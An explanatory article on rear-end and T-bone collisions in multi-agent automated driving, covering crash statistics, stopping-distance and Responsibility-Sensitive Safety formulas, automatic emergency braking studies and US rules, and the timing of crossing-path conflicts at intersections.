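# Rear-end and T-bone collisions in multi-agent autonomous driving, and how cooperative manoeuvres can prevent them

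## The two collision types and the part a third vehicle can play

In a rear-end collision, the front of one vehicle hits the back of the vehicle it is following. In a T-bone collision, named for the shape the two vehicles make on contact, the front of one vehicle hits the side of another whose path crosses its own. Americans also call this a broadside or side-impact crash. Both types recur at intersections, where traffic slows, stops and crosses, and both are a problem for automated driving.

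A rear-end collision can happen when a traffic light turns yellow and the first car in a single lane brakes. The driver behind expects it to continue through the light, brakes a moment too late, and runs into the back of it. A car that has been stopped at a red light for half a minute can also be hit from behind.

A T-bone collision can happen where a side street with a stop sign meets a main road. A driver on the side street looks too briefly before pulling out, and a car travelling at a steady speed on the main road runs front-first into the door of the emerging car. They collide because both cars are in the conflict zone, the patch of road their paths share, at the same time. In countries that drive on the right, a left turn across oncoming traffic can end the same way.

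Small changes in timing can turn one type into the other. If the car from the side street has finished its turn and is picking up speed along the main road when the other car hits it from behind, the result is a rear-end collision, although the driver's mistake was the same.

### How crash databases sort collisions

Official statistics rarely use these exact definitions. NHTSA's *Glossary* (2025), which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration provides for its crash statistics, comes close on the first, defining a rear-end crash as one in which a vehicle collides with the rear of another. For side impacts, the nearest category is "angle", which covers any collision between two vehicles that is not head-on, rear-end, rear-to-rear or a sideswipe (a light contact between two vehicles' sides). This category includes T-bones and oblique contacts that fit no other category, so a count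 of angle crashes includes more than T-bones.

The agency also classes each crash by its first harmful event, meaning the first thing that caused injury or damage. If a car waiting to turn left is hit from behind, rolls into the oncoming lane and is then hit in the side, the agency records a rear-end crash, even if the side impact did all the serious harm. If a driver swerves to avoid a T-bone and hits a pole, the crash counts as a collision with a fixed object. Stalled and abandoned vehicles on the roadway count as vehicles in traffic, while parked vehicles have their own category.

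Other bodies classify collisions by how the vehicles were moving instead of where they made contact. *Road Traffic Accident*, a set of definitions from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), limits rear-end collisions to vehicles moving in the same lane and direction, and places side impacts under "collision due to crossing or turning". Researchers who study prevention often prefer labels of this kind, such as "crossing paths", because they describe the situation before the crash, when it could still have been prevented. A crossing-paths crash can be a front-to-side impact, a front-to-front impact or a sideswipe. Some studies of driverless cars use the category "vehicle-to-vehicle intersection" crashes, which is also based on where and how the vehicles met. In that label, "vehicle-to-vehicle" means that two vehicles collided and does not refer to radio communication.

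Crash categories differ even within one country. The form used for New Jersey State Police's *Manner of Collision* has a separate line for a left turn in front of an oncoming vehicle, which the federal scheme would usually count as an "angle" crash. New Jersey's angle count therefore leaves out one of the standard ways a T-bone happens.

The unit of counting makes crash statistics as hard to interpret as the category does. NHTSA also publishes the number of vehicle occupants killed, sorted by where their own vehicle took the first impact. In 2024, that was the side for 5,238 of the 24,473 people killed (excluding motorcyclists) and the rear for 1,306. The side figure differs from the number of deaths in T-bone collisions because it includes people whose car slid sideways into a tree and leaves out anyone who died in the striking vehicle, which took the impact on its front.

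Counts of deaths and counts of fatal crashes also differ, because one crash can kill several people. The National Safety Council's *Type of Crash* attributes about 8,400 deaths in 2024 to angle collisions, more than to any other kind of collision between motor vehicles. The Council, a US non-profit, includes deaths up to a year after the crash and deaths away from public roads. NHTSA includes only deaths within 30 days of a crash on a road open to the public. Much of the gap between the Council's 8,400 and NHTSA's count of fatal angle crashes therefore comes from differences in what they count.

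### How common each type is

The fullest breakdown comes from NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023*, released in August 2025. It covers about 6.1 million police-reported crashes in 2023, on all kinds of road.

| Manner of collision | Share of all crashes | Share of injury crashes | Share of fatal crashes | Number of fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 28.5% | 27.2% | 7.2% | 2,701 |
| Angle (includes T-bone) | 22.7% | 29.4% | 18.7% | 7,044 |
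| Sideswipe | 14.8% | 7.5% | 2.6% | 967 |
| Head-on | 2.8% | 5.1% | 11.2% | 4,230 |
| All other crashes | 31.2% | 30.8% | 60.3% | 22,712 |

Rear-end crashes were the most common type, followed by angle crashes. Among fatal crashes, angle crashes were the more common of the two. About one angle crash in 200 was fatal, compared with one rear-end crash in 650, partly because there is little structure between an occupant and a vehicle coming from the side. Most fatal crashes were of neither type. The last row includes collisions with pedestrians, trees and poles, as well as vehicles that overturned. That limits how much reducing these two types could lower total road deaths, though together they made up a quarter of fatal crashes and half of all crashes.

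The fatal figures are a full count, while the others are estimates from a sample of police reports. The true share of rear-end collisions is probably higher than 28.5%, because police reports don't include the minor bumps that drivers settle between themselves, many of which happen in slow queues. NHTSA cautions on its *Traffic Safety Facts* portal that its sample-based estimates from 2016 onwards are not comparable with earlier ones, because it replaced the sampling system that year.

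Newer totals suggest that the overall number of crashes has not changed much. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) puts police-reported crashes at 6.18 million, a statistically insignificant increase, and fatal crashes at 36,297, down 3.9% from a revised 2023 count.

NHTSA recorded 10.9 million vehicles in crashes in 2023, and half of them crashed either in an intersection or in an intersection-related crash, for instance in the queue leading up to one. For vehicles in fatal crashes, the proportion was 30%. Vehicles in intersection-related crashes slightly outnumbered those that crashed inside the intersection when the crash only damaged property, but in fatal crashes, vehicles inside the intersection outnumbered the others by nearly three to one. This would be expected if rear-end collisions cluster on the approach and T-bones in the middle, but the agency's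 table does not split these vehicles by type of collision, so it cannot confirm the explanation.

The mix of collision types also varies by vehicle. In FMCSA's *Large Trucks in Crashes by Manner of Collision and Crash Severity, 2020*, a table from the US agency for truck and bus safety, 22.8% of the large trucks in fatal crashes were in "front-to-rear" crashes. That is about three times the share of rear-end crashes among fatal crashes of all vehicles in 2023. The years and units differ, but hardly enough to explain a gap that large.

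Europe has no directly comparable figures. The European Commission publishes "collision matrices" every year, and the newest cover 2024. According to NRSO, the road safety observatory of the National Technical University of Athens, they divide deaths by type of road user and by urban or rural area. They can show how many people died in collisions between a car and a truck, for example, but not whether the front of one hit the back or the side of the other.

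National tables give that detail, but their categories differ. NRSO's *Road fatalities by accident type, Greece 2012* has separate entries for "at angle" (18% of deaths), "side impact" (2%), "rear end" (6%) and "stopped vehicle" (15%) collisions. The angle and rear-end shares look close to the American ones. However, many of the stopped-vehicle crashes would probably count as rear-end in the United States, and counting them that way would more than double the Greek rear-end share. The same table shows 6.1 deaths per 100 rear-end accidents and 3.9 per 100 at-angle accidents, the opposite of the American order. One country's figures from 2012 are not enough to tell whether the roads, the vehicles or the categories made the difference.

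### Why driving is a multi-agent problem

In artificial intelligence and economics, an agent is anything that makes decisions in pursuit of a goal. On the road, an agent is a vehicle together with its human or automated driver. In multi-agent driving, several vehicles each make their own decisions, and the best action for each depends on what the others do.

A driver who sees a fallen tree in time can work out how hard to brake, because the tree stays where it is. Another car at an intersection is harder to plan for. Its driver may stop, speed up, or hesitate and then go, depending partly on what they think the first driver is about to do. Suppose two cars reach an intersection together from different streets. They crash if both go, and neither moves if both wait. Either car could safely go first, as long as both drivers agree on which one.

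Much of traffic law exists to settle such cases in advance. Drivers know from traffic lights, stop signs and priority rules what to do and what to expect of others. These work as long as everyone sees the sign, knows the rule and obeys it. They still leave much undecided, such as exactly how large a gap in oncoming traffic a left-turning driver should accept. Drivers settle the rest through small movements, such as slowing early to show that they will yield or edging forward to show that they will not.

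Those signals make prediction harder, because a car that edges forward changes the behaviour it must predict. A computer that first forecasts where every other car will go, and then fits its own path around the forecast, doesn't account for this effect, so the forecast may be right only if its own car stays still.

Drivers also differ in what they can see. A driver in a queue sees the brake lights of the car ahead but may not see why it is braking. A parked truck can hide a crossing car from one driver but not from another. Two drivers about to collide may both be obeying the rules and paying attention, yet be unaware of a hazard that someone a few metres away can see.

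### The third agent

In either type of collision, the striking vehicle makes contact with its front, and the struck vehicle is hit on its back or side. Neither term implies fault. In the stop-sign example above, the striking car had priority and the struck car's driver made the mistake. In a chain of rear-end collisions, the same car can be struck from behind and then strike the car ahead.

A third agent is a vehicle that is not part of an impending collision between two others but can act to change whether it happens. For example, on a main road with two lanes in the same direction, a van in the right-hand lane stops to let a car out of a side street on the right. The car drives across in front of the van to reach the left-hand lane, just as another car comes up that lane from behind the van. The van hides each car from the other. The van's driver can see both, one through the windscreen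 and the other in the mirror, and will probably not be part of the crash.

A third agent can help in three ways. It can warn one or both of the other vehicles about a vehicle they cannot see. It can move or hold back to give one of them space to stop or steer clear. It can also agree with the vehicles around it on the order in which they enter the conflict zone.

A third agent can also do harm, as the van did. Its driver stopped to be helpful, but this both invited the car out and blocked the car's view. A cooperative manoeuvre is a movement, or deliberate waiting, that a vehicle chooses partly for the benefit of other road users, and a manoeuvre can meet this definition and still have a bad result. To prevent a crash, the third agent has to notice the danger early enough and have a useful action available, and the others have to respond as it expects. It may also have to accept a delay or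 some risk to itself, even though the crash would not have involved it.

Drivers traditionally warn each other with horns, headlights and hand signals, but these are crude. A flash of the headlights can mean "go ahead" or "watch out". Vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication replaces them with radio messages sent directly between vehicles. Each vehicle typically sends its position, speed and direction several times a second. Radio can often reach a car hidden behind a truck or a building, but only vehicles with a receiver can use the messages.

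That limitation matters because most foreseeable traffic is mixed, with automated and human-driven vehicles sharing the road. Many of these vehicles have no V2V radio, and an automated car does not necessarily have one. People also respond to warnings later and less predictably than software does, and may ignore them. A third agent may see a collision coming but have no radio link to either of the vehicles about to crash, so it can use only its horn, its lights and its own position on the road.

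## How a rear-end collision happens

A rear-end collision happens when one vehicle slows or stops and the vehicle behind it does not slow in time. The driver behind must first notice that the car ahead is slowing. Brake lights show that it is braking but not how hard, and a driver who expects it to keep going, as at a yellow light, may take longer to react. The driver then moves a foot to the brake pedal, and the brakes take a moment to act. An automated car goes through similar steps with sensors and software. Either car closes part of the gap before it starts to slow, and it crashes if the remaining distance is too short for braking.

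### Stopping distance

Reaction time is the time from when a danger becomes visible to when the brakes begin to act. During a reaction time t, a car travelling at speed v covers a distance of v × t. If it then slows at a constant rate a, it takes v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers v²/(2a) in that time. Adding the two parts gives the full distance:

stopping distance = v × t + v²/(2a)

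Doubling the speed doubles the first part and quadruples the second.

Suppose car A is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h or 34 mph) towards car B, which is stopped 30 m ahead. A has a reaction time of 1.0 s, and its brakes slow it at 6 m/s². It travels 15 m before its brakes act and another 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 m while braking. A therefore needs 33.75 m to stop, which is 3.75 m more than the gap, so it hits B.

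A therefore hits B. Braking at rate a over a distance d reduces the square of a car's speed by 2ad. A has 15 m left for braking, so the square of its speed falls from 225 to 45, which gives an impact speed of about 6.7 m/s (24 km/h). A needed less than one more car's length to stop, yet it still has almost half its original speed at impact, because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres.

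Any of several small changes would let A stop just in time. Its brakes could act a quarter of a second sooner, or slow it at 7.5 m/s² instead of 6. A could approach at 13.9 m/s, which is 4 km/h slower. B could move forward 3.75 m, if a car ahead of it freed the space. But on a wet road where the tyres allowed braking at only 4 m/s², A would need about 43 m to stop and would hit B at about 10 m/s.

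### Time to collision

Engineers often judge how urgent a situation is by the time to collision, which is the time until two vehicles touch if neither changes speed or direction. For a car following another, it equals the gap divided by the difference in speed. A is 30 m from B and closing at 15 m/s, so the time to collision is 2.0 s.

That is twice A's reaction time, but A still crashes because it also needs time to brake. Time to collision does not account for braking time, which increases with speed. The table shows the outcome at different speeds for a follower that reacts and brakes as A does, with the time to collision with a stopped car fixed at 2.0 s.

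| Speed | Gap | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 10 m | 7.1 m | Stops in time |
| 10 m/s | 20 m | 18.3 m | Stops in time |
| 15 m/s | 30 m | 33.75 m | Hits at 6.7 m/s |
| 30 m/s | 60 m | 105 m | Hits at 23 m/s |

A warning that always sounded at 2.0 s would therefore be early enough in slow city traffic but much too late on a motorway.

Time to collision is also misleading when two cars travel close together at the same speed. The difference in speed is zero, so the formula gives no finite answer. Pu, Xie and Guo, in *Modeling Interactive Car-Following Behaviors*, follow a common convention and set the value to infinity, which they interpret as no risk of collision under those conditions. But suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 5 m apart, so that the time to collision is infinite. If the front car brakes at 6 m/s² and the rear driver takes 1.0 s to respond with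 equally hard braking, the cars collide about 1.3 s after the front car starts braking.

Researchers who use time to collision to pick out dangerous moments can miss tailgating when both vehicles hold the same steady speed. Pu and colleagues, for example, kept only moments with a time to collision between 0 and 10 s, which excludes this kind of tailgating.

### How much distance to keep

The simplest rules for a safe following gap depend only on the follower's own speed. *A Closed-Form Analytical Solution for Optimal Coordination of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Malikopoulos and Zhao, 2019) sets the minimum gap at a fixed standstill distance plus a time gap multiplied by the speed. With a standstill distance of 2 m and a time gap of 1 s, a car at 15 m/s would keep 17 m. That is enough if both cars brake equally hard and the follower reacts within a second. If the front car brakes at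 8 m/s² and the follower manages only 6 m/s², the follower needs almost 20 m. The shorter gap makes more sense in the paper's setting, where connected cars approach an intersection on planned paths and the controller checks the gap at every moment.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, allow for such differences in braking. Working at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, they proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical version of the ordinary duty to drive with reasonable care. Its first rule is not to hit anyone from behind. To follow it, the rear car must keep at least this distance, measured from its front to the back of the car ahead:

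minimum distance = v₁ρ + ½cρ² + (v₁ + cρ)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v₁ and v₂, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to c during that time, and must then brake at a rate of at least b₁. The front car's assumed maximum braking rate is b₂.

The table applies the formula to two cars travelling at 15 m/s, with illustrative values of 1.0 s for ρ, 2 m/s² for c, 6 m/s² for b₁ and 8 m/s² for b₂.

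| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ρ | What the rear car covers at its current speed before responding | 15.0 m |
| ½cρ² | Extra distance if it is speeding up at that moment | 1.0 m |
| (v₁ + cρ)²/(2b₁) | Its braking distance from the higher speed it has then reached | 24.1 m |
| − v₂²/(2b₂) | What the front car covers while braking hard, which adds to the available road | −14.1 m |
| Total | Minimum distance | 26.0 m |

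If the front car is stationary and the rear car does not speed up, the formula reduces to the stopping distance above. For A and B, it gives 33.75 m again.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also specify how the rear car must respond when the gap becomes too small, for instance because the front car has slowed. During the response time, its acceleration must not exceed c. It must then brake at b₁ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and once stopped it must not start again until the gap is safe. The minimum distance covers the worst outcome of this response, so no crash can happen while the gap is unsafe. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe during the drive. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which expresses RSS as formal models, also proves a safety theorem for two cars travelling in the same direction. It treats reversing separately, assuming that a car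 must stop fully before changing gear.

The proof holds only if the car ahead does not roll backwards and never brakes harder than b₂. The rear car has no way to determine how hard the front car can brake, so someone has to choose a value for b₂. If the value is too low, the gap will be too short when a car with strong brakes makes an emergency stop. A very high value treats every car ahead as if it were stationary, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that normal traffic could not flow that way. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads and for robotic drivers.

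If the front car runs into a stationary truck, it stops far more abruptly than its brakes could stop it, so no realistic value of b₂ accounts for such a crash. A follower with the same response time and braking as A that had kept the full 26 m would hit the front car at almost 10 m/s.

### How braking spreads along a line of cars

In a line of traffic, each driver responds to the car directly ahead, so one car's braking travels backwards as a wave. Whether the wave grows depends on how the gaps between cars compare with the drivers' reaction times.

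Suppose a line of cars is moving at 15 m/s with gaps of 12 m, and every driver has a reaction time of 1.0 s. Each car travels 15 m between the moment the car ahead starts to brake and the moment its own brakes act. This is 3 m more than the gap, so to avoid a crash its braking distance must be 3 m shorter than that of the car ahead. If the first car brakes at 3 m/s², it stops in 37.5 m. The second car has 34.5 m and must brake at about 3.3 m/s², and the third has 31.5 m and needs about 3.6 m/s². The seventh must brake at almost 5.8 m/s², and the eighth at 6.8 m/s². If the eighth can brake at only 6 m/s², it hits the seventh at about 5 m/s, although the first driver braked gently and nobody reacted unusually slowly.

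With gaps of 18 m, each driver would gain 3 m instead of losing it. Each could brake a little more gently than the one ahead, and the wave would fade. In this simple model, the wave neither grows nor fades when the time gap between cars equals the reaction time. Real drivers vary, and those who can see brake lights several cars ahead respond before the wave reaches them. In fog they can't see those lights, and ice lowers the braking rate at which drivers in the line can no longer stop in time, which helps explain why so many large pile-ups happen in bad weather.

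One collision can cause others. A car that hits another stops too quickly for the driver behind to match, as in the truck example. A collision can also push the struck car forward. If car A hits a stationary car B of the same weight at 6.7 m/s and they move on together, their shared speed is about 3.4 m/s. Even if both then brake at 6 m/s², they slide almost another metre, and B hits the car ahead if the gap is smaller than that.

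An automated car in the line can also pass the wave on. Pu and colleagues studied groups of three on two US highways, each with a human-driven car in front, a partly automated car in the middle and another human driver behind. Their data covered 150 pairs of automated cars and their neighbours over 4,504 time steps. In one sequence, the leader slowed, the time to collision between it and the automated car dropped, and the automated car slowed, followed by the driver behind it. The researchers trained a model to reproduce such movements and tested how closely it matched the recordings. They conclude that automated cars improve safety and stability, but a close match cannot establish this because it does not show whether the traffic would have been calmer or rougher without the automated car.

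### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) monitors the road ahead and brakes if a crash is about to happen. One part of the system adds force when the driver brakes too weakly, and another brakes when the driver does nothing. Most systems sound a warning first. AEB mainly shortens the reaction time in the stopping-distance formula. If it started to brake 0.3 s after B became visible, A would need only about 23 m and would stop well short of B. Designers cannot always make it brake that early, because a system that brakes at the first sign of danger will sometimes brake unnecessarily.

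The largest study of AEB's effect is *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), from PARTS, a partnership in which car manufacturers share data with NHTSA. The non-profit MITRE Corporation matched nine manufacturers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states from 2016 to 2023. It identified 7.7 million of the vehicles in those crashes and found that AEB reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49% (95% confidence interval: 48% to 50%).

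MITRE had no record of how far each vehicle had driven, so it could not calculate crashes per mile. Instead, it compared how often vehicles were the striking vehicle and how often they were the struck vehicle in two-vehicle rear-end crashes. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) should make a car less likely to strike the vehicle ahead, but the method assumes that it does not affect how often the car is struck from behind. Under this assumption, the number of times vehicles were struck can stand in for how much they were on the road.

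| | Striking vehicle | Struck vehicle | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AEB | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
| Without AEB | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

The first ratio is 58% lower than the second. Some of that difference has causes other than AEB, since vehicles with AEB are usually newer and their drivers may differ. The published estimate of 49% comes from a statistical model that adjusts for factors such as the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and the vehicle's model year.

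The reduction grew from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023 as the systems improved. They were less effective in the dark, in bad weather, on curves and at intersections. The benefit was also smaller for full-size pickups, and when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, a bus or a large truck. Models that failed NHTSA's braking tests also prevented fewer crashes in real traffic.

PARTS counted a vehicle as equipped if it left the factory with AEB, even if the driver had switched the system off. That probably makes AEB look less effective than it is when switched on. The study could also overstate AEB's effect, because it counted a crash as prevented if AEB reduced it to a bump too light for anyone to call the police. It excluded crashes with more than two vehicles, so it gives no estimate for chain collisions. It also did not measure injuries, so it would miss the benefit of a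 system that halved the impact speed without preventing contact.

### The US rule on automatic braking

Most new cars in the United States already have AEB. In 2016, NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, negotiated a voluntary promise from manufacturers to fit it to at least 95% of their vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) when loaded. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have kept the promise. The required performance was low, since a system could qualify by taking just 10 mph off the car's speed in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph. Many current systems do far better, but cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups were often rated marginal or poor in tests that IIHS (2026) published in October.

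In May 2024, NHTSA issued a final federal rule that would demand much more. The agency's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) traces the rule to a 2021 law that told the government to require AEB on all new passenger vehicles. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) write in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that vehicles must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision is imminent, and detect pedestrians by day and night. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

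Rear-end collisions are harder to avoid at high speed largely because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car braking at 6 m/s² needs about 10 m to stop from 25 mph and 64 m from 62 mph. At the higher speed, its sensors therefore have to detect real obstacles from much further away, without false alarms from harmless objects.

The rule's deadline for most manufacturers is still 1 September 2029. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a press release of 24 November 2026, announced a plan to move it to 1 September 2031. Despite the title, the extension is only a proposal, open to public comment for 60 days after its official publication. The agency says that in preliminary tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. It is also asking for data on false alarms and the dangers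 of unexpected braking.

Car manufacturers have opposed the rule from the start. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, argued in 2024 that it would frustrate drivers and raise prices without much benefit, and went to court in January 2025. According to Harris and colleagues, the court put the case on hold that February at the government's request, where it remained in April 2026. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calling the proposed extension an "unnecessary delay". The group finds the decision especially hard to understand because the government is also trying to speed up the arrival of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking.

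### Why the car in front can do little

AEB helps a car avoid hitting what is ahead of it. It does very little to stop another car from hitting it from behind, which depends on the following vehicle's reaction time, speed and brakes. In the example, B is already stationary, so even perfect brakes could not help it. Human drivers often run into the backs of driverless cars for the same reason, however quickly those cars react.

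When the front car is moving, braking harder can cause the car behind to hit it. Suppose car A follows car B at 15 m/s with a gap of 18 m. If B brakes at 6 m/s², A has room to stop behind it. If B makes an emergency stop at 9 m/s², its stopping distance is 6 m shorter, and A hits it at about 6 m/s.

In principle, B could escape by moving forward. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring a front car to speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind, but rejected the idea because the car might have to accelerate for the vehicle behind it and brake for the one in front at the same time. RSS lets a car work out a safe response to each neighbour separately and then follow the most cautious one. Under the proposed rule, the car would have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes much more computation. They also point out that a car in the middle lane of a busy highway,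 with others on every side, has no action that guarantees nobody will hit it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash, but does not guarantee that it will never be in one.

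## How a T-bone collision happens

T-bone collisions depend mostly on timing, unlike rear-end collisions, which depend mostly on distance. Two vehicles can safely cross the same patch of road at full speed if they do so a few seconds apart.

### Time windows in the conflict zone

A vehicle occupies the conflict zone from the moment its front enters until its rear leaves. If it is a distance d from the zone and travels at a steady speed v, it enters after d/v seconds and leaves after (d + w + l)/v seconds, where w is the length of the zone along its path and l is the length of the vehicle. Two vehicles collide if each enters the zone before the other has left.

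Suppose car D is waiting at a stop sign, with its front 3 m from the path of car C, which is travelling along the main road at 15 m/s. Both cars are 4 m long and 2 m wide, so the conflict zone is 2 m square. D pulls out and accelerates at 2 m/s². It enters the zone after 1.7 s and leaves it after 3.0 s. C needs only 0.4 s to cross the zone, so the outcome depends on how far away C is when D starts to move. The table shows what happens if C keeps its speed, and if its brakes start to act after 1.0 s and slow it at 6 m/s².

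| C's distance from the zone | C keeps its speed | C brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m | C passes in front of D | C passes in front of D |
| 19 m | C passes in front of D | D hits the rear of C's side |
| 23 m | D hits C's side | D hits C's side |
| 30 m | C hits D's side at 15 m/s | C hits D's side at 6.7 m/s |
| 40 m | C hits D's side at 15 m/s | C stops in time |
| 60 m | C passes behind D | C stops in time |

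The car that enters the zone second strikes the other with its front. D's driver makes the same mistake in every row, but D can be the striking car, the struck car or neither. Braking also helps less reliably than in a rear-end collision. At 19 m, C would just clear the zone if it kept its speed, but if it brakes, it is still in the zone when D arrives.

### Post-encroachment time

Time to collision is a poor measure of near misses between crossing vehicles, because it has no finite value if the vehicles would miss each other, even by a tenth of a second. Engineers therefore often use post-encroachment time, which *Can post encroachment time substitute intersection characteristics* defines as the time between one vehicle leaving the shared area and the other entering it. In the last row of the table, D leaves the shared area after 3.0 s and C, if it keeps its speed, enters after 4.0 s, so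 the post-encroachment time is 1.0 s.

Cameras can measure this automatically. The National Academies' *Site-Based Video System Design and Development* (2012) describes a trial at one intersection where drivers could turn left through gaps in oncoming traffic. In 15 cases, a car turned in front of an oncoming vehicle that arrived less than 10 s later, and one of these had a post-encroachment time of 1.78 s. In another 47 cases, the turning driver let the oncoming vehicle pass first, and the intervals were generally much shorter. The order of the vehicles matters as well as the interval. A driver who turns just behind a passing car can leave a very small interval with little danger, because the two vehicles are already moving apart.

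Short intervals help identify dangerous intersections only if researchers choose the right cut-off. *Methods To evaluate the effectiveness of certain surrogate measures to assess safety* used video from 18 intersections in the US state of Georgia to study left turns across oncoming traffic. Identifying the intersections with many crashes required a cut-off as low as 1 s, although 3 s was more commonly reported. *Evaluation of postencroachment time as surrogate* compared three versions of the measure with crash history and also found the best match at about 1 s. The two works are so similar in subject and method that they may not be independent evidence.

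Post-encroachment time is known only after both vehicles have passed, which is too late for a warning. *PRISA* (2026), a proposal for monitoring intersections with roadside laser scanners, describes a version that uses forecasts of the vehicles' paths. This can give an earlier warning, but the warning is only as reliable as the forecast.

### Misjudging a gap

Before crossing a stream of traffic, a driver must decide whether the next gap is long enough. Researchers call this decision gap acceptance, and usually measure the gap as the time until the next vehicle arrives. D needed a gap of at least 3.0 s. A left turn across oncoming traffic can take longer because its path is longer and curved.

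*Situation-Aware Left-Turning Connected and Automated Vehicle Operation at Signalized Intersections* (2019) cites a Californian study of 1,573 left-turn observations. Half of the gaps that drivers accepted were 6 s or shorter, and 15% were 4.1 s or shorter. In the paper's simulations, an automated car collided with oncoming traffic whenever it turned into a gap of less than 5 s. Many human drivers therefore accept gaps in which that car would have crashed. These drivers may turn faster than the simulated car did, or oncoming drivers may slow down for them. If the turn depends on an oncoming driver slowing down, it can end in a collision when that driver is distracted.

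Drivers also judge a gap partly by distance, which can mislead them about time. *Are you sure?* (Bontje and Zgonnikov, 2024) tested 17 drivers in a simulator. Each driver stopped behind a truck that blocked the view ahead. When the truck moved off, an oncoming car appeared 70 or 90 m away, 5.5 or 6.5 s from arriving, and the driver pressed a button to choose between turning and waiting. Drivers chose to turn more often when the car would take longer to arrive, but also when it was further away with the same time left. An extra 20 m had about twice the effect of an extra second.

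If two cars would arrive at the same moment, the one further away must be travelling faster. At 5.5 s from arrival, the car 70 m away was travelling at 46 km/h and the car 90 m away at 59 km/h. The drivers were thus more willing to turn in front of the faster car, which would have needed more room to stop and would have hit them harder. The experiment was small, and the oncoming car never slowed down, so the results cannot show how often this error leads to a crash on real roads.

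### Running a red light or stop sign

Traffic lights separate crossing streams of traffic by giving them green lights at different times. Many signals also show red in every direction for two or three seconds between greens, so that vehicles already in the intersection can leave. A driver who runs a red light late enough can still be in the intersection when the crossing stream gets its green light.

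*Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (Shetty, Yu and colleagues, 2021) examines a year of sensor records from an intersection in North Bethesda, Maryland. The northbound approach had about one red-light violation for every three changes to red around midday, and one for every nine at about 4 a.m. Few violations end in a crash. For crossing traffic, the paper uses a 1985 estimate of one collision for every 2,040 conflicts, which are situations where the vehicles would collide if neither braked nor swerved.

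Their measurements of the intersection help explain which cars are most at risk. Suppose a car runs the red light at 10 m/s and reaches the conflict zone 4 s after its light turned red. With a 3 s all-red period, that is 1 s after the crossing street's light turned green. The violator takes 1.7 s to clear the zone, so it is gone 2.7 s after the green. A car that was waiting at the line and accelerates at 1.5 m/s² takes 4.6 s to reach the zone, so it misses the violator. But a car that arrives at the line just as the light turns green and continues at 10 m/s reaches the zone in 1.6 s, while the violator is still in it. The violator would endanger the waiting car only if it entered the zone roughly 6 to 9.5 s after its own light turned red.

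A stop sign provides no all-red period, and a driver who ignores one leaves others very little time to react. D took 1.7 s to cover the 3 m from the stop line to the conflict zone. A car running the sign at 10 m/s would cover the same distance in 0.3 s, less than a normal human reaction time. The driver on the main road may see this car earlier but has good reason to expect it to stop.

### Entering in front of a hidden vehicle

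A T-bone collision can also happen because something blocks the drivers' view of each other. Shetty and colleagues analysed a common example, in which an automated car turning left at a traffic light without a green arrow must cross the oncoming lane when there is a gap. A queue of oncoming cars, waiting to make their own left turns, hides that lane. A sensor on the roof is not always high enough to see over the queue. The researchers calculate that a laser scanner mounted a foot above the roof of an average saloon car would be 68 inches (1.73 m) from the ground, while a light pickup is about 76 inches (1.93 m) tall.

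In the worst case, a car is approaching in the hidden lane and is just out of view when the automated car starts to turn. From the width of the lanes and the size of the vehicles, Shetty and colleagues work out that the oncoming driver first sees the turning car from 12 m before the conflict zone. To stop in time, the driver's stopping distance must be no longer than that:

v × t + v²/(2a) ≤ 12 m

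As before, v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking rate. Solving for the highest safe speed gives

v = √(a²t² + 24a) − at

The researchers assume a braking rate of 4 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.7 s, the fast end of their range for human drivers. The square root is √(7.84 + 96) = 10.2, and subtracting 2.8 leaves 7.4 m/s, or about 17 mph (27 km/h). At that speed, the driver travels 5.2 m before the brakes act and 6.8 m while braking.

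A braking rate of 4 m/s² is modest for a dry road, so the table also shows the limits for braking twice as hard.

| Reaction time | Highest safe speed, braking at 4 m/s² | Highest safe speed, braking at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 22 mph | 31 mph |
| 0.7 s | 17 mph | 21 mph |
| 1.0 s | 15 mph | 18 mph |
| 1.5 s | 12 mph | 14 mph |
| 2.5 s | 9 mph | 10 mph |

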